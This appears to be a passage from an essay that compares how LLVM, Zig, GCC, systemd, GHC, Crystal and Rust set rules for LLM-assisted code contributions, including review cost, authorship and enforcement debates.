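Suppose a PR reorganises 600 lines of working code. A reviewer needs three hours to check that nothing has broken, and the new arrangement will save other developers one hour. The project loses two hours even if every line is correct. If the author reduces the PR to the 50 lines that caused most of the trouble, the review might take 20 minutes and the project would keep most of the benefit. LLVM suggests making such changes smaller, simpler or more useful.

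Authors can also shorten reviews by supplying evidence. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution is a PR with a proof from Alive2, the tool that scottmcm wanted for checking Rust's optimisations. Such a proof leaves the reviewer much less to verify by hand.

The golden rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure either of the things it compares. LLVM acknowledges this and leaves the decision to maintainers, who can label a PR `extractive` and paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify it. Nelson had rejected a rule of "responsible and appropriate" use for Rust because people would argue over every case. LLVM's rule is open to similar arguments, but maintainers have a quick way to end them. They can also reject a bad PR without establishing whether an LLM wrote it, which is an advantage over Rust's approach.

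The two projects differ on several details, and neither is always the stricter:

- LLVM accepts LLM-written documentation that a person has checked and edited, while Rust bans it however much a person edits it.
- LLVM forbids review tools that post comments without a person checking them first. Rust allows such bots once a maintainer has approved them.
- LLVM's policy forbids using AI tools to fix beginners' issues. Rust makes a similar request, but only in its guide for authors.

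LLVM's policy now also has an exceptions section, with one exception, for a bot that uses LLMs to help maintain build files. During the drafting, Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, pointed to the exceptions section in QEMU's "much stricter" policy as a possible model.

Within the Rust project, rust-analyzer's policy is closer to LLVM's than to rust-lang/rust's, since it mainly requires contributors to take responsibility for their code. A mistake in rust-analyzer might give a programmer a wrong suggestion in their editor, but it can't miscompile their program, so a lighter rule makes sense.

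### Why Zig refuses even a perfect pull request

A newcomer's first PR often fails LLVM's test if a maintainer counts only the code. LLVM reviews such PRs anyway because some newcomers become regular contributors. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explains in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that the programming language Zig bans LLM-written contributions for the same reason. Cro compares reviewing newcomers' work to a card game in which "you play the person, not the cards", because most of a contributor's value comes after the first PR.

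Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing a newcomer's fix takes maintainers three hours and the fix saves them one. If one newcomer in ten stays and eventually saves them 100 hours, each review saves an average of ten more hours, for a net gain of eight. If only one in a hundred people who submit LLM-written fixes stays, that average falls to one hour, and each review results in a net loss of one hour.

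Cro argues that LLM help breaks the bet even when the PR is perfect. In *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, Tsai quotes the key passage, where Cro says that reviewing such a PR does nothing to help Zig gain "new, confident, trustworthy contributors". Willison called Cro's argument the best he had seen for a total ban, and Nethercote made nearly the same case for Rust.

The argument depends on how likely LLM users are to stay, and Cro doesn't show that they never do. Someone might use an LLM to get started and learn the codebase afterwards, and Rust's experiment is partly meant to find out whether this happens. The bet also doesn't apply to people the maintainers already trust. A total ban is simpler to apply, but it also excludes their LLM-assisted work.

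The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, keep their own modified copy of Zig. According to Willison (2026), they made Bun compile four times as fast by changing Zig's compiler, and said they wouldn't offer the change to Zig because of Zig's LLM ban. A Zig core contributor explained that the project would have declined the patch even without the ban, because part of it affected the design of the language and Zig had its own long-standing plans for the feature.

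### GCC's line at fifteen lines

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), one of the main compilers for Linux systems, adopted its rules on 29 July 2026, a week before Nelson's announcement. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* placed GCC near the stricter camp. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from LLM output. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026) explains that the phrase comes from GNU's older copyright rules and means roughly 15 lines or more.

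Copyright matters more to GCC than to Rust because GCC relies on the GPL. A line count is easy to apply, but it measures originality only crudely and does not measure quality. A subtle 10-line optimisation could break many programs and still fall below GCC's limit, whereas Rust would treat the same change as non-trivial and probably as too critical for its experiment.

GCC doesn't allow larger pieces of LLM-generated code into the compiler, but it accepts generated test cases of any length because maintainers can remove a bad test much more easily than bad compiler code. This gives GCC some of the benefit of LLMs making tests easier to write. Rust also wants those tests, but requires them as a condition for accepting LLM-written code.

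The table below shows how five projects would treat a 40-line bug fix and a test if an LLM wrote both and the contributor disclosed this.

| Project | The fix | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Refused | Refused |
| GCC | Refused | Maintainers may accept it |
| rust-lang/rust | Possible if a reviewer agreed beforehand and the other conditions hold | Same conditions as the fix |
| LLVM | Possible if the author has reviewed it and it is worth the reviewer's time | Same conditions as the fix |
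| systemd | Judged like any other code | Judged like any other code |

GCC's policy is clearer than Rust's about accessibility. It explicitly exempts screen readers, text-to-speech, translation, and help with spelling or grammar, provided the contributor checks the output. GCC has also set a deadline of the start of 2027 for reviewing its rules, while Rust's experiment has no end date.

Commenters on the Linux news site LWN argued mostly about enforcement in the exchange that lechynte summarises. One argued that unenforceable rules which punish honesty "breed dishonesty", a worry Turbo87 also had about an LLM ban in Rust. Another replied that liars eventually slip up, because they have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write.

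The maintainer of Linux's manual pages had tried enforcing such a rule and thought AI use was easy to spot in substantial patches from people who weren't regular contributors. When he confronted them, they admitted it. Some rewrote their patches by hand and others left. A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, thought instead that what a competent programmer produced with the latest models was "simply indistinguishable". Systemd had dropped its requirement to label AI help.

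Both could be right, because the manual-page maintainer was talking about occasional contributors and the systemd developer about skilled ones. To lechynte, this is the same survivorship bias that Jayan Sunil had described in the Rust debate. If maintainers can't spot the good AI-assisted patches, a labelling rule mostly affects honest contributors. systemd's decision avoids penalising them, but it also gives up the information that Rust needs for its experiment.

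The maintainer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, was more concerned about who would answer bug reports on the code in three years. Some submissions came from accounts with random names and disposable email addresses, and the people behind them then disappeared. He also found that reviewing an AI-written fix could take almost as long as writing one, because he had to understand it completely before taking responsibility for it.

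### GHC and the meaning of authorship

The developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, argued over many of the same clauses that summer. Peyton Jones (2026) sent them a draft policy on 10 July, informed by the policies of "other language communities". The developer Moritz Angermann asked whether code still counted as LLM-generated if a contributor studied an LLM's prototype and then reimplemented it by hand. Under Rust's policy, the new code is the contributor's own, while GCC's ban on anything "derived from" LLM output leaves the question more open.

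Peyton Jones (2026) circulated a revised draft on 21 July under which a contributor counts as the human author if they review, understand and take full responsibility for every line. This is almost the reverse of Rust's rule that editing can't change how a text was originally created. Wolfgang Jeltsch objected that someone who only guides and checks an LLM is a reviewer, because an author is the person who created the work. Another participant suggested that "ownership" better described what the policy required.

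Peyton Jones kept the term "authorship" but limited it to "the purposes of this policy". He thought it would be odd to have to retype a one-line change proposed by Claude if he would have written the same change himself. Nelson had already dropped a similar retyping rule from Rust's draft.

The two definitions serve different purposes. Peyton Jones wanted a person to vouch for every line of GHC, and an LLM's user can do that after careful study. The Rust project also wanted to spare reviewers from reading LLM prose, which is no more pleasant to read when someone vouches for it. One infrequent GHC contributor made this point when withdrawing support from the revised draft, which no longer expressed a preference for human-written code. They expected to wade through LLM-written descriptions and reviews, each with a note that someone vouched for it.

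Another commenter questioned GHC's expectation that authors spend substantially more time on a change than its reviewers, because nobody can observe that time and a change that took days to write can still be hard to review. They wanted to judge whether a change was ready for review, which is closer to LLVM's test. They also thought that requiring people to declare AI use added little, because anyone willing to ignore the duty to understand their code could also omit the declaration.

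### Did another project adopt Rust's text?

Users of Crystal, another programming language, gave the clearest endorsement of Rust's policy. The opening post of the forum thread *Rust's LLM policy* praised Rust for allowing LLM use while protecting reviewers and everyone else from having to read too much generated text. Another participant liked the clear boundary because it would save maintainers from repeating the same argument about good and bad AI use "on 65 separate PRs". But several participants preferred GHC's policy, and the thread ended without a decision to adopt either.

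It also shows that some participants had not followed events in Rust closely. One believed that Rust's developers had received thousands of AI-generated bug reports and fixes, but Nelson's announcement mentions "dozens" of LLM-written PRs and gives no figure for bug reports.

The participant kojix2, who usually drafted Crystal PRs with an LLM, opposed a complete ban. Another suggested treating PRs as sources of ideas that a project's own AI agents could improve for its maintainers. Others answered that the maintainers would still have to sort the useful ideas from the bad ones. One recalled Hacktoberfest, an annual event that encouraged open-source contributions and left many maintainers with low-effort PRs that took more of their time than they were worth.

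Other projects' borrowing is hard to trace to Rust. LLVM's policy is older than Rust's and credits Fedora, a Linux distribution, for some of its wording. GCC's policy doesn't mention Rust, and neither did Peyton Jones when he introduced the GHC draft. Projects read one another's rules and chose what suited their licences and maintainers.

The most useful part of Rust's announcement for kojix2 was Nelson's remark that reviewing consists of decisions. While using LLMs to work on neglected Crystal bugs, kojix2 had found that many were disagreements about how the language should behave. An LLM could write a patch for either side, but Crystal's developers still had to choose one and maintain it for years.
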